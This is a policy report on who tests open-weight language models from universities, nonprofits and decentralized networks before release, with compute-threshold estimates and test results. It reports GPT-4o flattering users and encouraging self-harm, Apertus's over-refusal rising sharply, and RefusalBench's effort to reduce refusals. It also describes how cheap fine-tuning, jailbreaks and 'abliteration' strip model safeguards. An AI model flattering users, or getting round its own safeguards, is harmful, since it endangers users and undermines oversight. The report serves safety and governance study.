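# Who must test open AI models released by universities, nonprofits and decentralized networks

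## What does testing before release involve, and why is it different for these developers?

Testing an AI model before release means checking whether it could help someone do serious harm and how well its safeguards hold up. Large AI companies use salaried staff and outside testers for this, and legislators have mostly written their rules with such companies in mind. But universities, nonprofit laboratories, volunteer groups and networks of independently owned computers also train large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code), and they often give the finished model away. Whether a law applies to these developers depends largely on how much computation they used in training. Their ability to test a dangerous model properly depends on money, expertise and whether anyone can stop the model's release.

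### Open weights

Training a language model produces a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model responds to any input. Many companies keep the weights private and run the model on their own servers, which receive users' requests and send back answers over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

"Open source" is a stronger claim because it implies that the training code and data are also available. Most publicly released models do not meet that standard, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The volunteer project BigScience came close with BLOOM. Anyone can download the model's weights, data and code, but its licence restricts some uses.

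Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders look for flaws, adapt the model to neglected languages, and run it on their own machines without sending private data to a company. The same review puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so most researchers can study one closely only if somebody else releases the weights.

Once an open model is published, nobody can recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.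 A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models, can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users but not anyone who has already saved the file or finds it on another site.

After publication, the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. The developer of an open model can write an acceptable use policy, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had one. They note that even when a policy exists, the developer usually has no practical way to detect a breach.

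Users who hold a model's files can also disable its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that filter requests and answers, which users can switch off. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can undo them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an earlier update in Bengio's series, cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to make models resist misuse. Casper and colleagues add that even a model that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning may be vulnerable to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars.

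The most promising exception is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot restore what the model never learned. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% as much computation as training. But the evidence is mixed. Filtering did little for gpt-oss, and a model trained without material on biological weapons can still answer questions about them if the user pastes in the relevant scientific paper.

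So whatever a developer wants to learn or fix, it has to learn or fix before the weights go out.

### The tests, in order

Few developers have described the whole sequence of testing before release. Thinking Machines, an American company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, did so in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which is a useful guide to what a well-funded company does.

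Testing usually starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether the model can materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological attack or a computer intrusion. In biology, testers might ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol or to supply practical know-how that textbooks leave out. In cybersecurity, they have the model try to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or move through a small simulated network.

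A small team can fairly easily run a published set of such questions. Writing good ones is harder, because the writer has to know what a correct answer to a dangerous question looks like. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI drew on internal biology data to test gpt-oss, some of it created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI also compared the model's scores with those of human experts where it had them. Staff who do this work need access to hazardous information, and their employer needs a way to keep it secure.

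Developers of open models then usually judge the scores by marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what people can already download. Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling largely on this basis, since models as strong in the dangerous fields were already public. The test is sensible for a single release but weak for a long series of them, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

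The next step is safeguard testing. Testers make harmful requests directly, then try to get round the refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick the model into complying. Thinking Machines paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. This work takes many hours from people who know the languages and the jailbreaking techniques. For an open model, the results also go out of date quickly, because they cover the model as released, before anyone has altered it. They still give some indication of what ordinary users will encounter, since most of them will never alter the model.

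In a modification test, the developer fine-tunes its own model as an attacker would, to see how dangerous it could become. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's own best training methods. Thinking Machines describes a narrower test, in which it trained versions of its models to comply with harmful requests and then repeated the dangerous-capability evaluations on them. This shows what the models can already do when they don't refuse, but reveals less about what a determined expert could add.

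The difference between those two tests matters a great deal for a developer without money, because removing a model's refusals can be cheap, while fully simulating a well-funded attacker is expensive and needs specialists whom few universities employ for the purpose. Nobody has settled how much testing is enough. Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing is computationally prohibitive and that researchers do not yet know which attacks are essential and which are redundant. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that, for evaluations in general, regulators should not impose a burdensome test where a lighter one works equally well, but that they can follow this principle only if researchers document how well each test works and how much it costs.

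Lack of money is not the main reason that these tests are rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One met all four of the evaluation approaches that the paper proposes for such models, and most met none. The best-known open-weight developers of that period include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI, which are all well funded by academic standards. A university that skips the modification test is not unusual, because most of the industry skips it too.

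Outside review guards against developers judging their own models too leniently. Thinking Machines gave early access to four organizations, each covering a different subject. FAR.AI, for instance, looked at weapons and cyberattacks, while Apollo Research looked for signs that the models might scheme or sabotage. OpenAI ran some of its biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit. Somebody has to pay outside testers or persuade them to work for free, and the testers need time with the model before release. For open models, they also need more than chat access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that auditors must have the weights themselves because attackers will have them too.

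After testing, someone has to decide whether and how to release the model. Tse and colleagues sort the outcomes into three zones. A green model is released in full, a yellow one is released in stages or only to approved users, and a red one is withheld until a new evaluation clears it. Companies already commonly delay releases. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines was previewing Inkling-Small while withholding its weights for testing, and Z.AI let selected security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights. Outright refusal to release a model appears mainly in written policies and proposals. Meta's safety framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes it, rules out releasing a model that reaches its "high" risk level, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the whole field should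 follow the same rule and not release a model that nobody can release safely.

This last step costs almost no money, but it requires a person or committee with the authority to say no, and control over every copy of the weights. OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviewed the gpt-oss tests, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Other kinds of developer may have nothing similar.

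### Four kinds of developer

The most useful questions about any of these projects are who owns the model, who pays for it, and who could stop its release. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with developers from 14 open projects, answers these questions fairly clearly for three of the four kinds of project.

Universities are the most conventional of these developers. AI Singapore builds its language models at the National University of Singapore. Its interviewee described a good deal of bureaucracy, with most outside contributors signing an agreement that sets out what they will do, partly because the university has a reputation to protect. Partners and donors supply much of the support. The university is an established legal body with managers who could presumably stop a release, but that power is of limited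 use if no one there is qualified to judge the danger.

A nonprofit laboratory such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle has a simpler structure. One institute employs the researchers, directs the work and has authority over the model. It too relies on donors and partners, who have influence but no formal control. Of the four kinds of developer, this one looks most like a company, but it lacks the product revenue that would ordinarily pay for a testing department.

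It is harder to tell from outside who is in charge of a volunteer collaboration. BigScience brought together more than 1,000 people from over 250 organizations to build BLOOM, and the French government subsidized its time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. A participant from another project, EleutherAI, recalled government by committee that "took a lot of work, a lot of time", but Linåker and colleagues found that Hugging Face, which coordinated the project, had between 12 and 45 people on it full-time, that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that its chief scientific officer had the final say.

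EleutherAI began as a looser group of volunteers who met online. It has since become a nonprofit with a core team that controls its main software, so it is now much easier to say who could refuse a release.

All three questions are difficult to answer for a decentralized network, in which many independent parties lend their computers over the internet to train a single model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes that each contributor should own a share of the model in proportion to the training it supplied. *SoK* (2024), a survey of AI systems built on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls), describes networks in which some participants do the training, others check and record the updates, and others stake money on the updates in return for part of the rewards. The costs, and perhaps the ownership, are therefore spread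 across many participants. A participant who objects to a release can withdraw its own computers, but the rest can carry on. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a true peer-to-peer network may have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

Pre-release testing also requires a period when the model is finished but still private. If the participants' machines hold full copies of the weights during training, there may never be such a period.

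Some of these networks, however, have an organizer that is easy to find. For example, the company Prime Intellect organized the training of INTELLECT-1, which it presented as a demonstration of pooling computers from around the world.

### Unfunded and ownerless releases

These developers can face two separate problems. The first is an unfunded release, in which a known developer controls the model and could test, delay or withhold it, but cannot afford the testing. Most university and nonprofit projects risk this. The second is an ownerless release, in which no identifiable person or body controls the model, so nobody could be required to test it. A leaderless network risks this, and a volunteer collaboration can have either problem or both, depending on how it is run.

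The distinction matters because what helps one may do nothing for the other. A grant, free computing time or a public body that tests models at no charge would help Ai2 or a university directly. The same help might well get a leaderless network's models tested, but no one would have the power to act on alarming results.

Such a network would not necessarily be short of money. *Protocol Learning* envisages networks with several orders of magnitude more computing capacity than any single organization could assemble. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) points to Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. These are the hopes of people who favour the technology, and Bitcoin's growth is weak evidence about AI training. But if they are even partly right, a model with no owner could one day be the largest of these developers' models, and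 its network could have ample money for testing but nobody with the power to require it.

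## How close have these projects come to the scale that the law covers?

Two Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus in 2025. Training it took about two-thirds of the computation at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. No other university, nonprofit, volunteer group or decentralized network appears to have come closer to that threshold. The largest model that independent participants have trained over the internet took about a twentieth of the threshold amount.

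Laws count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, usually counts as "general-purpose" in the EU, and its provider has some basic duties. This is a low threshold, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. Above 10^25, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate it and reduce its risks. US state laws on frontier developers start at 10^26, a thousand times the lower European figure.

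### Estimating a model's compute

The usual estimate for a language model needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model processes during training, and text processed twice counts twice. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

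The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on general-purpose models, but only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the estimate should count only those "active" parameters. The difference can decide whether a law applies. Suppose that a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the correct figure is 3.6 × 10^24, well under it.

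BLOOM, the volunteer model from 2022, is dense and easy to work out. Its technical report, *BLOOM* (2022), gives 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens:

6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. BLOOM took about 1.08 million hours of chip time, and the fastest configuration reached 156 trillion operations a second on each chip. If the chips had sustained that speed throughout, the total would have been about 6.1 × 10^23 operations, so the true figure should be somewhat lower. The two methods' results differ by more than the 30% error that the Commission allows, but both put BLOOM above 10^23 and far below 10^25.

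Apertus is a closer call. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

They also wrote a short program that includes operations the formula leaves out, such as those for comparing each token with the others around it, and got 6.74 × 10^24. Even if that were 30% too low, Apertus would still be under 10^25. However, this figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The legal total also includes later fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate private training data.

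### The largest models so far

The table covers models that their developers trained from scratch. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula's inputs for the three decentralized models and for K2, from the LLM360 project and its partner, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Ai2 gives the size of the largest version of Olmo 3, and The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* gives the size of the training dataset. The compute figures are estimates from the formula, except for Apertus, where the table uses the team's own figure because it is better.

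| Developer | Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 10^25 | Increase needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 times | 15 times |
| University | K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 18 times | 180 times |
| Nonprofit | Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9 times | 87 times |
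| Volunteers | BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 26 times | 260 times |
| Decentralized | Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times | 210 times |
| Decentralized | Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 times | 350 times |
| Decentralized | INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 times | 1,700 times |

INTELLECT-1 is the only model in this comparison trained with fewer than 10^23 floating-point operations. EleutherAI's older GPT-NeoX-20B, which is not in the comparison, probably also falls below that level, because a model with 20 billion parameters would need about 830 billion training tokens to reach it, more than twice as many as BLOOM used.

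Covenant-72B matters more than its modest compute suggests. Its developers let anyone with suitable hardware join without approval, whereas INTELLECT-1 and Consilience relied on approved participants. It used slightly more compute than BLOOM, which BigScience had trained on a state supercomputer about four years earlier. It also scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, slightly ahead of both K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B dates from 2023, though, so Covenant-72B is not a frontier model.

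Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 does not belong in the table because it began with QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, although more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2's training. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to produce any weights that a developer reuses counts towards the new model's total. A small project's model can therefore come near a threshold that the project's own computers could never have reached. Whether the project then becomes legally responsible for the model is a separate question.

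### When a model might cross

Apertus is the project most likely to cross 10^25 floating-point operations first, and it may do so without adding parameters. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, announced Apertus 1.5 in July and plans regular updates. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the new version keeps the same two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and adds reasoning and non-text input. If the team keeps training the same weights from one version to the next, the compute accumulates, and roughly 7.8 trillion tokens beyond the original 15 trillion would take the larger model past 10^25.

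Growth at universities and nonprofits is hard to predict because they train few large models and depend on irregular grants. Comparing BLOOM with Apertus gives only a weak forecast, since they are just two models and came from quite different kinds of project. Apertus took about 17 times as much compute as BLOOM and came out about three years later, or roughly 2.6-fold growth a year. At that rate, a publicly funded model would reach 10^26 operations around the middle of 2028.

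Ai2's funding is a more concrete sign. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that new Nvidia systems came online in May as part of a $152 million award from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. In October Ai2 introduced software for training large mixture-of-experts models. Only active parameters count toward training compute, so Ai2 could release a much larger model than Olmo 3 without using much more compute.

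Decentralized networks have further to go but may be growing faster. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the computing used in the largest decentralized runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020. It has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the leading companies. If that rate continued from Covenant-72B, whose report appeared in March 2026, a decentralized run would pass 10^25 operations in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year.

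That is probably too fast, because the tiny early runs inflate the average growth rate since 2020. Between the reports on INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B, compute rose only eightfold, or about fivefold a year. If that slower rate continues, the dates move to early 2028 for 10^25 and mid-2029 for 10^26. Finding participants may also be difficult. Lidin and colleagues expected each one to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which rules out home computers, and they had to extend the training schedule because fewer took part than planned.

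Epoch AI also estimated how large such networks could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest shared computing effort so far. A network with its peak power could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is over the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns against reading too much into this comparison, because simulating proteins is very different from training AI models. A more generous comparison uses the Bitcoin network, which represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

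Epoch doubts that decentralized developers will catch up with the leading companies this decade, and estimates that their largest training runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. But the law's thresholds stay fixed unless someone changes them, so a decentralized network or a university could cross one while remaining far behind the leading companies.

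### What compute leaves out

Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it afterwards, and the cost of using large amounts keeps most small organizations out of scope. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call compute the best available proxy for a model's abilities before release. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a threshold as a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny, since compute is an imprecise measure of how harmful a model may be.

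The main problem with any fixed threshold is that it becomes outdated as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research suggesting that better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that has held since the EU adopted its Act in June 2024, a developer today could match a model trained then with 10^25 FLOP by using about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the amount used for Olmo 3. The nine-month figure is an average and may not apply to dangerous abilities in particular.

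Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, is another gap. The small model can acquire abilities that originally took a lot of compute to develop. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute that went into the larger model or the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data. A university could therefore train a modest model on published answers from a much stronger one and count only the compute it used itself.

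In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. This can add substantial ability with far less compute than pretraining. The simple formula understates the compute used, because it leaves out generating the attempts, including those the developer discards. For INTELLECT-2, generating the attempts took about four times as much compute as training on them. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard, which seems to include these attempts.

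A training threshold can't account for what happens after release. Many recent models, including versions of Apertus and Olmo, can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often do better with more computing time. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this undermines laws built around training compute. Part of his case was that pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits. That looks less persuasive now, since Epoch was still reporting rapid growth in frontier training at the end of 2025, but his point about reasoning doesn't depend on it. Whoever downloads an open model decides how much computing time to give it.

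A specialized biological model that generates only protein or DNA sequences would normally fall outside the Commission's 10^23 criterion, however much compute it used, because it produces no language, images or video. Such a model could still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a far larger chatbot.

Training compute can also overstate how capable a model is. Decentralized training is less efficient because participants exchange updates less often to save bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that a run spread across 10,000 machines or clusters might need six times as much compute as a run in a single data centre to get the same result, although it extrapolates from experiments with far fewer. On that estimate, a model trained this way with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained in a single data centre with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

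Some large runs produce weak models. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 24% on MMLU, against 33% for INTELLECT-1. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. They tested a version from the project's first run, and later versions may be better. Covenant-72B, with less than twice the compute of Consilience, scored 67%. Consilience and Covenant-72B each used between 10^23 and 10^25 floating-point operations, so EU law would by default put them in the same category.

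## What testing have these projects done before release?

Before releasing Apertus 1.5 in 2026, the Swiss team behind it removed the models' refusals and then tried to get the models to help with weapons, military techniques and sexual abuse. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that one sufficiently bad result could have stopped the release. The other leading university, nonprofit, volunteer and decentralized projects are not known to have run comparable tests. They have mostly published results on general ability, and some have added scores for bias, toxic language or refusals. Those scores give little indication of how much a model could help an attacker.

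### The volunteer models of 2022

When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, it was probably the largest dense language model that anyone could download. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes 32 evaluations of the model's abilities in areas including language, mathematics and factual knowledge. The main text reports no test for bias, toxicity or dangerous capabilities. The team had made many design choices to improve the model's coding, but it underestimated the difficulty and cost of the coding benchmarks and never ran them. It also couldn't afford some of the comparisons it wanted with OpenAI's GPT-3.

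EleutherAI based its case for releasing the model on arguments rather than test results. Black and colleagues wrote that they took the fear of misuse seriously but found it flawed. They argued that researchers outside a few companies needed a large model to study the risks of large models, and that earlier public releases had already led to papers on topics such as how models memorize their training data. They also argued that the governments and companies rich enough to train such models were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them.

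The point about research access is still good. The comparison with governments and companies is weaker, because giving everyone else a model that is dangerous in a state's hands does not make it safer. The risk from a model of this size in 2022 was probably small either way. But the same argument would justify releasing any later model, however capable, so it is not a substitute for testing.

BigScience put more effort into rules for the people who built and used BLOOM. Its members wrote an ethical charter that committed the project to inclusivity, openness and responsibility. They released the model under a licence that forbids uses such as exploiting minors or giving medical advice, and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the restrictions. A company with lawyers will probably respect such a licence, but someone planning a serious crime has little reason to.

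The tests of BLOOM mostly measured its ability, which the paper *BLOOM* describes as competitive with that of other large models of the time. BigScience also checked for social stereotypes in English and French. The project's charter, licence and bias test were all reasonable, but none of them would have revealed whether BLOOM could help someone make a weapon.

HarmBench and WMDP, two of the benchmarks that later teams used most, did not appear until 2024, so judging either project by current practice would be unfair.

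### Bias, toxicity and refusals

Ai2's most recent language models are too small to show how Ai2 tests large ones. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents five base models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, is a better guide.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports two groups of safety tests. Ai2 ran one group, carried over from its earlier models, while it was still training. It held back four other benchmarks:

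- ToxiGen, on hateful language about minority groups
- BBQ, on social bias in answers to questions
- StrongReject, on whether jailbreaks produce useful harmful answers
- WMDP, on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks

Holding tests back is good practice, because a team that sees the scores throughout training may end up tuning the model to them.

Ai2's safety reporting also improved between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardized test reports, examined the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 and found that Ai2 had reported its safety results only as an average over six datasets, so readers could not tell whether the model did badly on toxicity, say, and well on everything else. Ai2 had also reported no risk assessment. For the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, Ai2 published scores for individual benchmarks. Its overview of the tests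 still does not give a score at which Ai2 would have withheld the model.

Xu and colleagues ran several benchmarks on both Apertus and other developers' models, so the results are directly comparable. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HarmBench: harmful requests that succeed (lower is better) | WMDP: correct answers on hazardous knowledge | BBQ: bias (higher is better) | ToxiGen: hateful language (higher is better) |
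|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2 | 51.4 | 65.2 | 70.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5 | 53.5 | 67.6 | 81.8 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9 | 54.9 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1 | 56.7 | 80.5 | 86.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.0 | 49.8 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6 | 45.8 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 57.1 | 72.0 | 87.3 |

The HarmBench average combines two kinds of attack with very different results. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model complied with only 1.3% of plain harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B did far better overall, so a small open model can be harder to trick than this. On a benchmark of harmful requests that include images, attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time against the smaller Apertus model, 28.5% against the larger one and 18.0% against Google's Gemma 4 12B.

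Training Apertus to be more careful also made it refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On a set of such requests, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of training, and the larger model's from 2.9% to 67.6%. A model could reasonably refuse some of those requests, so the rise is more informative than the final figures. Xu and colleagues list over-refusal among the models' limitations.

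Nous Research, which also organized the network that trained Consilience, treats frequent refusals as a defect to measure and reduce. Its *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, a set of 166 handwritten prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. Nous used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to identify which answers were refusals. Fewer refusals earned a higher score, except in three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide and self-harm), where Nous counted refusals as correct. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 51.3 for Grok 4, 11.3 for GPT-5 and 5.6 for gpt-oss-120b.

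There is a serious argument for reducing refusals. They get in the way of novelists, doctors and security researchers, and on an open model they will not stop a determined attacker, who can remove them. Xu and colleagues come close to agreeing when they write that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". But refusals still affect the many people who use a model without modifying it. RefusalBench shows that Hermes 4 answers more often, but not whether its answers would help anyone do harm. A developer that deliberately reduces refusals has more reason to test for that, and it is unclear whether Nous did.

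For the first Apertus release, Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tested whether the models copied training text, which matters mainly for copyright and privacy. They planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, and the models did not reproduce them to any unusual degree, even when a passage had appeared 128 times. The models did recite some famous works, including parts of the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, because the training method that prevents copying fails when a text appears in many slightly different versions.

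### Dangerous capabilities

WMDP comes closer to measuring danger than the bias and refusal benchmarks do, but it is a multiple-choice exam and a poor substitute for a practical test. A model may pick the right answer and still be unable to guide someone through the work. Scores also rise with general ability, as they did by about two points between the two versions of Apertus. For that reason, Xu and colleagues used WMDP as a rough indicator and did not try to lower the score.

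The team relied more on a manual review of every release candidate. To test the models' abilities separately from their refusals, it made "abliterated" copies, suppressing the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse. Testers questioned the copies and the originals in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They held long conversations with the originals, pretending to have innocent reasons for their questions.

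The abliterated models, whose refusals had been removed, produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none of the recipes the testers examined had enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what is already on the web. The testers also found no useful military knowledge. For sexual abuse, the testers used cases from published Swiss Supreme Court decisions. The new models refused more reliably than Apertus 1.0 and, once abliterated, were no more helpful than other abliterated models of the same size.

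The test for propaganda in less widely spoken languages was fairly undemanding. Testers checked whether the models could write text that free online AI detectors would miss, and the models could not. This result is only mildly reassuring, because few people run a social media post through a detector before believing it.

The team also gave three outside organizations early access. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland found that the models were of limited use for hacking, lagged well behind other common open-weight models, and formatted their output too unreliably to automate attacks. The other two, the Cyber-Defence Campus and the Spiez Laboratory, belong to the Swiss defence ministry. A university in a small country can evidently find such expertise nearby, though a group of online volunteers might struggle to. Xu and colleagues state that the Spiez Laboratory received the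 models to evaluate for weapons risks, but don't report what it found.

The review's full results and a recommendation from the head of safety and security informed the decision to release or withhold the models. Some findings were bad enough that the team had to judge whether release was still acceptable. For instance, the models warned users about dangerous health advice in every language tested except the less common one. The team released them anyway because other widely used open models did worse. Thinking Machines used the same marginal-risk reasoning for Inkling, and it has the same weakness here.

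The weapons review assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home. It left a significant gap by excluding the making of biological and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that they require specialized equipment or materials. Xu and colleagues consider such tests important for frontier models but not a main concern for a medium-sized one. That is plausible for Apertus today. But biology is one of the two fields that OpenAI examined most closely in gpt-oss, and the Swiss review would not be enough for a university with a stronger model.

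Abliteration is also only the less demanding half of a modification test. The other half is training the model further on biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss but the Apertus team does not report attempting. Among more ordinary tests, the team only partly covered suicide and self-harm, and it did not finish adding INTIMA, a benchmark concerning how people interact with AI systems, before the release.

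The team did all this for models below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. After two trillion more tokens of pretraining, the larger model reached about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate. Apertus also comes with two EU documents, a summary of the training data and a document on transparency and copyright that the team published voluntarily, but neither is evidence of safety testing. Xu and colleagues don't claim that either satisfies a legal obligation.

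It is unclear whether anyone ran dangerous-capability or modification tests on INTELLECT-3 or Covenant-72B before release. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect's technical report, refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss. Neither reference is evidence of a safety test on INTELLECT-3 itself. Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with other models on general ability. Participants in its open training run may also have had copies of the model before there was a finished version to test.

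### Testing after release

Fully open projects reply that they expose their models to more scrutiny than any company's internal testing could provide. Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in its *Olmo 3* announcement. The Apertus team publishes its weights, data, code and training recipes, along with copies of the model from each major stage of training. Outsiders can therefore search the data for hazardous material or compare the saved copies to find out when an unsafe behaviour first appeared, neither of which they can do with a typical commercial model.

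This kind of scrutiny has already improved Apertus. Users of version 1.0 noticed that long conversations tended to break down, especially when they switched languages, which none of the team's benchmarks had measured. The developers added an automatic check for repetitive output to their tests for version 1.5. Openness also makes testing cheaper because projects can share tools. The Apertus team ran its benchmarks on software that EleutherAI originally built and gave away.

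Outside scrutiny is unreliable, though. Linåker and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads, and that users flocked to each new model and soon moved on to the next. An obscure model may therefore get no serious testing. Even willing reviewers can struggle to find the information they need. *EvalCards* describes piecing together Olmo 2's results from several tables, then consulting other papers to work out how Ai2 had measured them. The work was slow, even though *EvalCards* suggests that open models generally come with more information than closed ones.

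The more serious limitation is that testing after release can improve only the next version, because nobody can recall published weights. That is tolerable if the model rambles, but not if it can guide someone through making a nerve agent.

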